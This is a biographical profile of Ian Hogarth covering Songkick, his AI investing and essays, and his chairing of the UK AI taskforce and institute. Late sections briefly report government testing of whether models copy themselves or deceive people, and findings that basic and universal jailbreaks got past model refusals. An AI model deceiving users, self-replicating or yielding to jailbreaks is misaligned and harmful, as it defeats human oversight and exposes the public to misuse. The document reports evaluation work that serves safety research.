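# Ian Hogarth: from Songkick founder to chair of the UK AI Security Institute

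## Engineer, company founder and investor

Ian Hogarth is a British engineer, entrepreneur and investor. In June 2023 the government appointed him to chair the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for dangers. He had previously run a concert-listings company for eight years and invested his own money in dozens of AI start-ups. He therefore knew the industry he was appointed to examine and owned shares in some of its companies.

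Most of the AI discussed here is machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples. To train a program to recognise tumours, an engineer shows it thousands of labelled images, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A foundation model is a machine-learning system that is trained on very large data sets and has many different uses. The UK government's press release on Hogarth's appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Google Bard and Claude as examples. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier last year may not be there today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is beyond the current frontier and means a system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Alignment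 is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It is difficult because a program that learns from examples may learn something other than what its developers wanted.

Angel investors put their own money into very young companies in return for shares. They usually invest small amounts in many companies, since most will fail. A venture fund pools other people's money, and its partners choose the companies and take a share of the gains.

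### Cambridge, Beijing, Singapore

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge and graduated with a first. He then did a master's degree in machine learning, according to his Amsterdam Dance Event speaker page, *Ian Hogarth*, which adds that he "loves dystopian robot takeover narratives". Hogarth writes on his website that he built an early computer vision system in 2004 to classify images of cancer biopsies. He does not say whether this was his master's project, though the subject and date would fit.

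He then spent a year in Beijing learning Mandarin at Tsinghua University. Accounts differ over the university, but Michelle You, later his co-founder, recalled in Y Combinator's *Female Founder Stories* (2015) that she met him at Tsinghua when both were studying Chinese. City AM's profile *Kicking live music up a number of notches*, from about 2012, also lists Tsinghua. He went from Beijing to Singapore to work for the management consultancy Bain & Company, and left to start a company.

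### How Songkick worked

Hogarth founded Songkick in 2007 with Michelle You and Pete Smith, his best friend from university. The two men had quit their jobs to force themselves to settle on an idea. Michelle You, a magazine editor living in New York, kept missing concerts even though she subscribed to many mailing lists. She asked them for a program that would scan her iTunes library and email her when any of those bands came to town. They took the idea to Y Combinator, an American programme that gives very young companies a little money and a chance to present to investors, and won a place in its summer 2007 batch. Hogarth, a former DJ, told City AM that he and his friends had stopped saving up for CDs and were saving up to see bands live.

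Songkick first had to find out what music a user liked. An early review, VentureBeat's *Behind the online service* (2008), describes a plug-in that read the music library on the user's computer and tracked changes to it. Users could also follow artists one at a time, and by the time the company described its service to Hypebot, a music-business site, they could import their Facebook likes or their profile from the listening service Last.fm.

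Finding the concerts was the harder part, because no complete list existed. Songkick wrote crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy information from them. Hogarth told SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, that the crawlers visited 127 ticket vendors; American Songwriter's *Ian Hogarth Says Songkick Is Changing Music Fans* later put the number at 150. Michelle You recalled in *What it really takes to build a tech company* that they checked hundreds of sites every hour, including venues' pages and MySpace. The software then cleaned up the entries and matched those from different sources. Fans added concerts the crawlers missed, such as free shows in record shops.

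When an artist a user followed announced a new date in that user's city, Songkick sent the user an alert with links to ticket sellers. If the user bought a ticket, the seller paid Songkick a small fee. These fees brought in money from the start, and the company later began to sell tickets itself. By Michelle You's estimate, it was at one point ticketing about a third of London's concerts.

Hogarth justified the business by saying that around half of all concert tickets went unsold, mostly because people never heard about the show. Songkick also often said that its users went to twice as many concerts in the year after signing up as in the year before, but people may sign up for concert alerts just when they have decided to go out more. The growth in users is easier to believe. City AM reported 6 million visits a month in about 2012, and Hogarth, in *My talk from YC startup school*, spoke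 of about 10 million fans a month some two years later. His speaker biography at the technology conference Slush credits him with taking the company to 12 million monthly users as chief executive. The Line of Best Fit's *Songkick acquired by Warner Music Group* gives a figure of 15 million, but that dates from 2017, after he had stopped running the company.

Investors funded Songkick's growth. Index Ventures invested $4 million in December 2008, and the American firm Sequoia Capital invested later. Hogarth says in *Ian Hogarth*, his profile on his current fund's website, that he raised more than $20 million in total. In 2010 he and Smith also started Silicon Milkroundabout, a job fair for east London start-ups that were struggling to attract graduates.

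### The merger and the lawsuit

Songkick knew which fans wanted to see which artists but had few tickets of its own to sell them. CrowdSurge, which Matt Jones had founded in London in 2008, sold tickets on behalf of artists, mostly in presales to fans before the general sale, but lacked Songkick's knowledge of what fans wanted to see. The two companies announced their merger on 4 June 2015 in a press release that claimed 10 million monthly fans and more than 10,000 ticketed events a year (Songkick, 2015). *Songkick and CrowdSurge merge* (Cooke, 2015) reported that the merger came with $16 million of new investment. The merged company kept the name Songkick, and Hogarth and Jones ran it as co-chief executives.

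The merger is also the most likely reason why some accounts name Jones as a founder of Songkick. Jones founded CrowdSurge and joined Songkick eight years after it started. Reports from before 2015 name Hogarth, Smith and Michelle You as the founders, or mention three founders without naming them. In a January 2016 blog post, *New Year, new roles*, Hogarth called Jones one of his "new co-founders", and when the company sold its listings service in 2017, the announcement called Jones "CEO and co-founder".

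In America the new company competed with Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter and the owner of Ticketmaster. Many American venues have exclusive contracts with one ticket seller, so Songkick sold tickets from the artists' own allocation, up to 10% of seats, which artists could sell to their fans through a company of their choice. This won it some famous clients, including Adele, whose team wanted to keep touts away from her tour. On 22 December 2015 Songkick sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in Los Angeles under antitrust law. According to *Songkick settles Live Nation litigation* (Cooke, 2018), its main allegation was that Live Nation used its position as promoter, venue operator, artist manager and ticket seller to stop artists from working with Songkick on presales.

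Hogarth was still co-chief executive when the Ticketmaster lawsuit was filed. IQ Magazine's *Songkick loses a CEO, gains a chairman* (2016) reported his move to chairman on 7 January, about two weeks later. *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth*, a profile by the journalist John Thornhill (2019), says that he was no longer directly involved in the business when the battle with Ticketmaster came, which is true of most of the litigation but not its beginning. He was still drawn into the case after the move, and told Thornhill how hard it was to give sworn testimony and to have every document he had ever sent scrutinised.

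The suit went badly at first. In 2016 the court refused Songkick a temporary injunction and threw out its challenge to the 2010 merger of Ticketmaster and Live Nation, according to *Songkick to Kick Ticket Selling Business* (2017). Songkick then added a claim that Ticketmaster had stolen its trade secrets with the help of a former CrowdSurge employee. The company split in July 2017, when Warner Music Group, whose owner was already a large investor in Songkick, bought the website, the app and the name. Thornhill reports that the sale helped finance the lawsuit. Warner did not disclose the price, but The Music Network's *Ticketmaster acquires Songkick after settling lawsuit for $110m* (2018) gives it as $5 million. The ticketing business, which kept the lawsuit, closed on 31 October 2017. Jones blamed Live Nation and Ticketmaster for blocking it in America.

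Live Nation settled on 12 January 2018, shortly before the trial. Hogarth, Michelle You and Thornhill all say it paid $130 million, but Pollstar's *Live Nation Acquires Songkick Assets In Settlement* cites a lump sum of $110 million from Live Nation's financial filings, "exclusive of the amounts paid to acquire the other assets". Those assets included the ticketing platform, an anti-tout algorithm and a set of patents. The $130 million figure probably includes them, which would put their price at about $20 million, though this is an inference.

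A later criminal case supported the claim that Songkick had added late. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ticketmaster Pays $10 Million Criminal Fine for Intrusions into Competitor's Computer Systems* (December 2020) describes what Ticketmaster admitted. A former employee of the victim company had kept passwords to the online tools its artists used to track ticket sales. After joining Live Nation, he gave the passwords to Ticketmaster executives, and in 2014 he logged in to one of the tools in front of at least 14 colleagues at a company meeting. He also pointed out that the web addresses of the rival's unpublished ticket pages contained sequential numbers. By trying the next numbers, Ticketmaster staff could see which artists were about to use the rival and try to dissuade them. Prosecutors charged five counts of computer intrusion and fraud but agreed to defer prosecution for three years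 if the company paid the fine and kept to the terms.

The Department of Justice did not name the victim. Hogarth's profile identifies it as Songkick, while *Ticketmaster pays a fine to settle charges of computer intrusion and fraud*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, identifies it as CrowdSurge. Both are partly right, because the intrusions began in 2013 or 2014 against CrowdSurge, when Hogarth was running Songkick as a separate company, and continued until December 2015, six months after the two merged.

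The antitrust claim was left undecided and never came before a jury. A similar claim went to a jury in 2026, when a group of American states won a separate case against Live Nation after the federal government had settled, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Live Nation Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*. Warner sold Songkick's listings service in November 2025 to Suno, a company whose AI generates music.

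### Small cheques

Hogarth began investing in machine-learning start-ups in 2014, while he was still running Songkick, and invested more after he stepped back. By April 2019 he had backed about 40, at £5,000 to £10,000 each, and was spending a couple of days a week with founders. If that range held for all of them, he had invested roughly £200,000 to £400,000 in total, a small sum by the standards of technology investing. Through these investments he got to know many companies and held a stake in any that later became large.

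Hogarth's early investments were varied. Thornhill lists Cleo, which applied machine learning to personal finance, a company that used it to make insect farms more productive, and a Canadian maker of cleaning robots. Hogarth said that he looked for technical expertise and for founders who understood their market, especially how much power the established firms held. The second criterion seems to reflect his experience with Ticketmaster. According to his website, he has now invested in more than 50 start-ups that apply machine learning, including the defence company Helsing and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When he took public office, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

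The lawsuit also made him curious about how politics and economics shape technology. He told Thornhill that *The Entrepreneurial State*, by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, had upended his view of the world. The book persuaded him that entrepreneurs like himself built on knowledge that the state had created. In 2019 he became a visiting professor at the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose, which Mazzucato had founded at University College London. By then he was also co-writing the annual *State of AI Report*.

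### Plural and Phasecraft

In 2021 Hogarth co-founded Plural, a venture fund that invests in young European technology companies and recruits experienced entrepreneurs to do the investing. *Ian Hogarth*, an entry in the business directory The Org, lists him as a partner there since August of that year. Besides investing larger sums than an angel investor, a partner answers to the people whose money is in the fund. The investor who leads a funding round also normally negotiates its terms and stays close to the company afterwards.

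His Slush biography lists two investments he led, Proxima Fusion and Unitary. Proxima Fusion is developing power plants based on the stellarator, a machine that confines extremely hot gas in a twisted magnetic field so that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. Unitary makes AI that looks for harmful material online and considers its context, since the same image may be abuse in one post and news in another. Both investments fit the preferences in his Plural profile, where he writes about technologies that could change many industries at once and about making the internet safer for children.

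He also chairs Phasecraft, which writes software for quantum computers, which use the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales to attempt calculations too large for ordinary computers. The Slush biography lists this post and his partnership at Plural alongside his role as chair of the government's AI institute. He sold shares to take the government job but remained an investor.

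## What Hogarth wrote about AI and governments

Through his investments, Hogarth saw where AI was heading before the public could. "It made me feel quite uncomfortable," he told TIME in September 2023. By then he had been writing about AI for five years, as co-author of an annual survey of the field and in two long essays of his own.

### The State of AI Report

Hogarth started the State of AI Report in 2018 with Nathan Benaich, an investor who came to AI through a doctorate in cancer research and computational biology. The report is a set of slides, and the 2025 edition ran to 313 pages, according to the report's own index. The writers select what they consider the year's most significant work in research, industry, politics and safety, and since 2025 they have also surveyed people who use AI in their jobs. They take no sponsorship from AI companies, but they invest in them. *The Year AI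 Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition, notes that Benaich acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them.

Each edition of the State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold or a deadline so that readers can check it. A year later, the writers mark each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a line of explanation, and leave the original wording unchanged. They are marking their own work, and the report advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

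Hogarth co-wrote the first five editions of the State of AI Report, from 2018 to 2022. TIME's profile credits him with six years of the report, but the sixth edition came out in October 2023, after the profile and after he had taken public office. Its cover names Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) thanks three other collaborators, and Benaich (2026) presents the ninth edition, *State of AI Report 2026*, without Hogarth.

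In the published scores, 21 of the 39 graded predictions in the five editions he co-wrote were hits, 4 were partial hits and 14 were misses. That is 54% right outright, or 59% if a partial counts as half. The next three editions had 12 hits out of 30, which is 40%, or 55% with partials counted as half. Most of these predictions were of unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so random guessing would have been right less than half the time.

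The writers predicted the actions of companies better than those of governments and dealmakers. Many of the predictions they missed came true later. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The idea behind that prediction also appears in an essay Hogarth wrote in 2018.

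### The argument of "AI Nationalism"

In June 2018 Hogarth published *AI Nationalism* on his website, after nine months of giving it as a talk to researchers, investors and politicians. He used the term to describe states competing over AI by funding, protecting and controlling their own companies and talent. He predicted this competition and warned that nationalism was "a dangerous path".

He began with how machine learning could unsettle the balance between countries. It would create huge businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested best might end up the richest. It would make new weapons and cyberattacks possible. It would also speed up science, which he thought might matter most, since a state that used AI to help build the first practical fusion reactor could pull ahead of everyone else. Governments had not left oil or nuclear technology to the market, and he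 did not expect them to leave AI to it.

Most governments would start from a weak position. Seven companies, all American or Chinese, were making most of the commercial gains, and they paid little tax abroad. Hogarth quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who feared that other countries would have to let these companies profit from their citizens in return for welfare subsidies from the American or Chinese government. Hogarth called this a new kind of colonialism. Smaller countries did have talent. He guessed that only about 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and Britain and Canada had far more than their share.

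He then listed what a state could do, starting with the actions that governments had taken most often:

1. Fund research and universities.
2. Shape standards and regulations to suit domestic companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a large customer of domestic companies.
6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
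8. Block their partnerships with foreign companies.
9. Nationalise them.

Hogarth expected governments to move down the list over the next few years and to spend much more. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had gone from no staff to more than 100,000 in three years. If states responded to AI in the same way, he wrote, investment could rise to between 10 and 100 times its 2018 level. Progress would probably speed up, and AGI would arrive sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

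His British example was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought for £400 million in 2014, before its most famous results. Hogarth admitted that the sale had made sense, because DeepMind had no revenue and would have needed almost half a billion dollars to do the same work alone. He also thought Google had been an excellent parent. But he still thought Britain was probably worse off, and he asked whether the government should have blocked the sale or should now buy DeepMind back. Conservative MPs answered such questions by bringing up British Leyland, the carmaker whose nationalisation had gone badly, and he complained that Labour's leaders were more interested in railways.

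In the long run, Hogarth wanted AI to be a global public good, like GPS or the English language, looked after by a non-profit body that would be a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He thought a period of nationalism would come first, and that Britain should invest in its own companies and protect them so that it would have a say in what followed. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he gave little reason to expect that a strong Britain would use its influence to press for cooperation rather than become one more competitor.

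Hogarth's term "AI nationalism" caught on quickly. The Next Web used it within two weeks in *Expert predicts 'AI nationalism' will change geopolitical landscape* (2018), and Spence (2019), in *The birth of AI nationalism*, wrote that the forecast "does not appear to be an exaggeration". In *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, McInerney used Hogarth's definition to criticize AI nationalism. She argued that talk of an AI arms race with China draws on old Western fears of Asian people and encourages unsafe development and mutual suspicion. Her main target was an American government commission, and Hogarth had shared some of her worry. But he had also written of an "arms race", though mostly as a figure of speech, and predicting such a race can encourage governments to take part in one.

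### How the forecasts turned out

Governments have since become more willing to stop takeovers. Since January 2022 British ministers have had the power, under the National Security and Investment Act, to block or undo deals in 17 sensitive fields, including AI. In 2018 Hogarth had named five British AI companies that were still independent and asked what the government would do when a foreign giant tried to buy one. Ministers have rarely used their new power on companies of this kind. In 2024 they let SoftBank of Japan buy one of the five, Graphcore, and the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo buy another, Darktrace.

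Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, the best-known failed takeover, fits his theory less well than it seems to. The American chip company agreed to buy the British chip designer in 2020 and gave up in February 2022. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists the collapse among the survey's best predictions. British and European regulators had been investigating the deal, but the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it, although a state that put its national champion first would not have done so.

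Hogarth identified semiconductors as the weakest part of China's strategy, and America later targeted them. He did not list export controls, though, because he was thinking mainly of states guarding their companies and less of states withholding hardware. In May 2019 the American government restricted what American firms could sell to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In October 2022 it barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machinery for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. But in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its rules accordingly in January 2026.

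Hogarth wrongly predicted that American antitrust action against Google and Amazon "will not materialise", because Washington would want strong companies to compete with China's. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over its search engine and in January 2023 over its advertising technology, and judges found that it had broken the law in both cases. The Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. Google did argue, much as Hogarth had expected, that breaking it up would hurt America in its technological race with China.

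The race also sped up, as Hogarth had feared, though mainly with private money. No government has nationalised a leading AI developer. By his later count, funding for companies trying to build AGI rose from $23 million for DeepMind alone in 2012 to $20 billion for at least eight organisations in 2023.

### "We must slow down the race to God-like AI"

In 2018 Hogarth described an AI race between states and praised OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step towards AI as a public good. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, which the Financial Times published in April 2023, he described a race between companies, chiefly DeepMind and OpenAI. By then OpenAI had investors.

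The essay opens at a London dinner party in February 2023, where Hogarth asked a prominent researcher how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the man replied. Hogarth noted that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more, but he went home thinking about his four-year-old and became angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting everyone alive "without democratic oversight". He had funded AI companies himself, including Anthropic, and wrote that by "they" he really meant "we". *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, Al-Sibai's account of the essay, features this admission prominently.

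Hogarth thought the abbreviation AGI was too mild, so he wrote "God-like AI" instead. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. This idea is narrower and more alarming than AGI in the usual sense, and the essay switches between the two, although someone could accept that AGI was close and still doubt that God-like AI was.

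Hogarth was alarmed because the computing power used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, while work on alignment had barely begun. The 2021 State of AI Report had found fewer than 100 alignment researchers at the leading laboratories. They made up about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's. Hogarth wrote that physicists could calculate before the first nuclear test that the bomb would almost certainly not set fire to the atmosphere, but that nobody could do a similar calculation for a large AI model.

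He made several proposals:

- Legislators should question the heads of the laboratories under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI, what security problems they had found and how confident they were of controlling it. Independent experts should cross-examine them.
- Governments should control access to the most advanced chips.
- The laboratories should coordinate closely or even merge.
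- Regulators should treat narrow AI systems like new drugs, which companies may sell after trials, and God-like AI like research that makes viruses more dangerous, which governments restrict much more tightly.

He called the most drastic version of the last idea "The Island". Researchers would work on God-like AI only inside a highly secure facility disconnected from outside networks. Attempts to build it anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing could leave until it was provably safe. His precedent was CERN, the non-profit particle physics laboratory near Geneva run by a group of governments. He also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

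### Objections and replies

Longreads, which recommends magazine writing, called the essay "insightful — but also terrifying". Others criticised such fears. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, mocked the pause letter and called people who held these fears "doomers". The research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, a critic of large language models, said companies used talk of dangerous, God-like AI as "hype" to attract attention and money. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers.

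Hogarth had reported these criticisms in the essay and replied that the present and future harms of AI overlap, and that such a rich industry could afford to deal with both. He pointed out that Gebru had also advised against trying to build a god. His answer works for only some of his proposals. Questioning executives under oath could expose both biased and dangerous products, but The Island would not help someone denied a loan by a biased program.

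An essay on the website of the security expert Schneier argued that a pause was unrealistic, since many of the people who issued the warnings were building AI as fast as they could. It also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects the dangers to come gradually enough for people to change course.

On the first point, Hogarth said that many leading researchers privately admitted they had no way to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome governments stepping in. A later statement, which Clark reproduces, supports him. Its signers, who include the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that society may need the "option to buy time" and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Hogarth's evidence for the second point was thinner. He noted that OpenAI's models had gone from the bottom tenth of bar exam results to the top tenth in a single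 generation. Higher exam marks don't by themselves mean that a model is more dangerous, but such rapid improvement does make it harder to count on a long warning.

If alignment is as immature as Hogarth said, nobody could prove a powerful system safe, and the Island's rule would amount to an indefinite ban. A body for AI similar to CERN would also have to absorb companies worth billions of dollars, most of them American, and persuade China to take part, whereas CERN did not have to take over successful businesses. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* argues that agreement is possible because no state gains by losing control of its own military systems, and because countries have reached agreements on contentious issues before. That gives states a reason to negotiate, but it does not settle how they would verify each other's compliance. Krasodomski (2026),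 in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, still sees a leading role for Britain if it can bring in both America and China.

Hogarth thought it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up governments, but the British government appointed him two months later without one. He also thought China was unlikely to race ahead because of American chip controls and the Communist Party's caution. China has not overtaken America, but *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* quotes Benaich's finding that models from the Chinese company Alibaba were the basis for 40% of new adaptations on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

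### Since 2024

Hogarth wrote about DeepMind again in the Financial Times in November 2024. In *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?*, Hogarth (2024) described the race to build AGI as one that a London company had started, and asked how Europe had "lost its lead". In 2023 he had said that DeepMind "fired the starting gun" on a race that might end in disaster. The 2024 essay does not mention that danger or call for a slowdown.

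In 2018 he had asked whether the state should have blocked the sale to Google. Now he blamed a shortage of investors bold enough to keep the company independent, and he put his hopes in founders who had built companies before. More than 60% of partners at top venture funds in Silicon Valley had been founders and chief executives, he wrote, against 8% in Europe. He told founders not to sell too early, citing Skype, which he thought could have become Europe's first trillion-dollar technology company. He gave governments a smaller role: they should remove obstacles such as Germany's expensive notaries and stop universities from taking large stakes in their researchers' companies. Oxford took 27% on average, he wrote, while Stanford typically asked for 1% to 5%.

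Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs* replied that Hogarth had missed the main cause. It cited the French entrepreneurs Olivier Coste and Yann Coatanlem, who argue that investors avoid risky ideas in Europe because failure costs too much there. By Coste's estimate, restructuring costs a large company the equivalent of two to four months' wages per worker in America and about 24 months' wages in France. This would help to explain why the bold capital was missing. Hogarth's explanation also suited his business. He named Plural as a fund run entirely by experienced founders, and he praised Proxima Fusion and Helsing without mentioning, in the version on his website, that he had invested in both.

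The 2024 essay was about European growth, so its omission of God-like AI does not prove that Hogarth had stopped worrying about it. His emphasis had started to shift soon after he took office, when he told TIME that his team would prioritize near-term risks such as cyberattacks and the design of dangerous pathogens. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security". Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had also taken on social questions, including bias and the manipulation of public opinion, and had invited grant applications to study them.

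## Building the taskforce and the institute

In April 2023, the month Hogarth's essay on God-like AI appeared, the British government committed £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Hogarth became its chair on 12 June, and the government announced the appointment six days later.

### A start-up inside government

Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, a small unit led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. That unit had moved quickly because its leader was an outsider from business with delegated authority and direct access to the Prime Minister, and ministers wanted to repeat this arrangement. Hogarth reported to Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and to the Technology Secretary.

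The Vaccine Taskforce had more leverage over companies than Hogarth's taskforce did, because it was a customer with a great deal of money to spend. Hogarth's taskforce wanted AI companies to let officials look for dangers in unreleased products, but it could not force them to agree. In June the UK government said only that companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models.

Hogarth set out the limits on his freedom in his first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose most senior official answered for its spending under the usual Treasury controls. Ministers answered for it in Parliament. Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, came in as director to lead the civil servants. Hogarth admired his "'General Groves' energy", a reference to the army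 officer in charge of the Manhattan Project. Hogarth had used that project in 2018 as his example of how fast a state can build. He chaired the taskforce part-time while remaining a partner at Plural. He helped recruit its researchers, met AI companies and reported on progress.

The same report, dated 7 September, announced the taskforce's new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June the government had given it a broader brief that included building up Britain's own capabilities in foundation models. Under the new name, it had the narrower job of testing the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

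### Hiring, and how Hogarth measured it

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April and had three years' experience. The second progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), describes recruiting leading researchers to government as the hardest part of the job, since AI companies offered prestige and far more money. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote.

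His early recruits included Yarin Gal, who became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge, who helped plan the research. In October 2023 Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on how to govern AGI. Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, joined to work on harms to society. An advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

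Geoffrey Irving, who led a team at Google DeepMind working on alignment, was probably the recruit who mattered most to Hogarth. Irving is best known for "debate", a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. The hope is that people can judge arguments about problems too hard for them to solve, and so supervise systems more capable than themselves. In July 2023 a potential recruit had told Hogarth that he might hire some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Hogarth announced that Irving was joining as a research director, along with Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who would lead work on AI's effects on society. Krueger was returning to academia, and Chowdhury was leaving three months after Hogarth had announced her arrival.

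The taskforce also relied on outside organisations. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits brought cybersecurity expertise, and Apollo Research studied whether models deceive their users. The taskforce had 11 such partners by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by the following February.

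Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June 2023 to 50 in early September and 150 at the end of October. By January it had reached only 168, and the departures may have slowed its growth.

This was reasonable to count while the team had no results to show, and Hogarth published the figure both when growth was slow and when it was fast. But every year of experience counted equally, so Irving, with eight years in machine learning, added no more to the total than eight people with one year each. The total also left out expertise in biology and espionage, which the team needed. It could not show whether the tests were any good, or whether companies handed over their models in time and fixed what the testers found. Hogarth's last report in the series, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), announced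 test results and gave a headcount of more than 30 technical researchers, but no total for years of experience.

### Bletchley and the four kinds of test

Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Hogarth's team opened it with ten-minute demonstrations of what could go wrong, from deliberate misuse to loss of human control. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including America, China and the EU, agreed that AI "poses significant risks". Nine leading companies also made a non-binding promise to let governments test their next models before and after release. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had already promised the taskforce access in June, so the summit widened that arrangement and tied it to model releases.

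A week before the summit, Sunak had announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The change gave it a larger mission and a long-term future, and Hogarth credited the decision to Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary. Even Yann LeCun, who had mocked the pause letter that Hogarth signed, welcomed the institute and hoped it would bring "hard data" to a field full of "wild speculations".

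By February 2024 the institute had begun pre-deployment testing, and Hogarth described four areas of work:

- **Misuse:** how much a model would help someone planning a chemical, biological or cyber attack.
- **Societal impacts:** how AI systems affect the people who use them, and what people use them for.
- **Autonomous systems:** whether a model acting largely on its own can copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful models.
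- **Safeguards:** how well a model's protections hold up against people trying to get round them.

Assessing a model's danger requires both the misuse and safeguards tests. A model may have the information needed to make a dangerous chemical but refuse to provide it, so the danger depends on how easily someone can overcome the refusal. In April 2024 the institute tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", requests worded to get past a model's refusals, worked on them.

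The institute published these results in May 2024, along with Inspect, its software for running such tests, which anyone can use for free. It also announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it tested. Hogarth wrote that the next concern was agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, because they could help a criminal act as well as learn.

### From safety to security

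In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. Other DSIT programmes would handle bias and freedom of speech. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would take a leading role in testing models from any country.

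Critics saw this as a retreat. Hogarth insisted that security had been the focus all along and said that the institute had built a team to evaluate "serious risks to the public". In the statement quoted in Raywood's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*, he called the crime team and closer ties with the national security community "the next stage of tackling those risks".

His progress reports support his account of where the emphasis lay. In September 2023 he gave cyberattacks and biological threats as his main examples of risk, and he put the head of GCHQ on his advisory board. But he had also hired Chowdhury, brought in a non-profit to design "social evaluations" and made societal impacts one of the four areas of testing. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, by then the institute's director, was more direct about the change and counted a "more focused remit"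 as an achievement (Beaumont, 2025).

The institute kept more of its earlier work than its new name suggests. Kyle wrote in his letter that the government could not ignore risks that come from the models themselves, without any criminal involvement. The institute still studies alignment and how AI might manipulate people, and in 2025 it published an experiment in *Science* on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. It mainly lost work on bias. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, but developing remedies is different from examining a new model before its release.

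Beaumont joined as director from GCHQ, where he had been chief AI officer. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a further step away from safety. The institute's later work does not fit that reading well. In November 2026 its directors wrote to the Prime Minister about the danger of losing control of AI, the central fear of Hogarth's 2023 essay.

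### The institute in 2026

By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It had priority access to a national programme of AI computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and could award more than £15 million in research grants. The taskforce had helped start that programme in 2023 by supporting Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. Without such machines, government researchers could run only small experiments of their own, however much access companies gave them.

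The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. In work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks, it found dozens of weaknesses in the companies' safeguards, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's refusals on many different questions. These findings are better evidence of the institute's value than its researchers' years of experience, because a company can repair a weakness once it knows about it.

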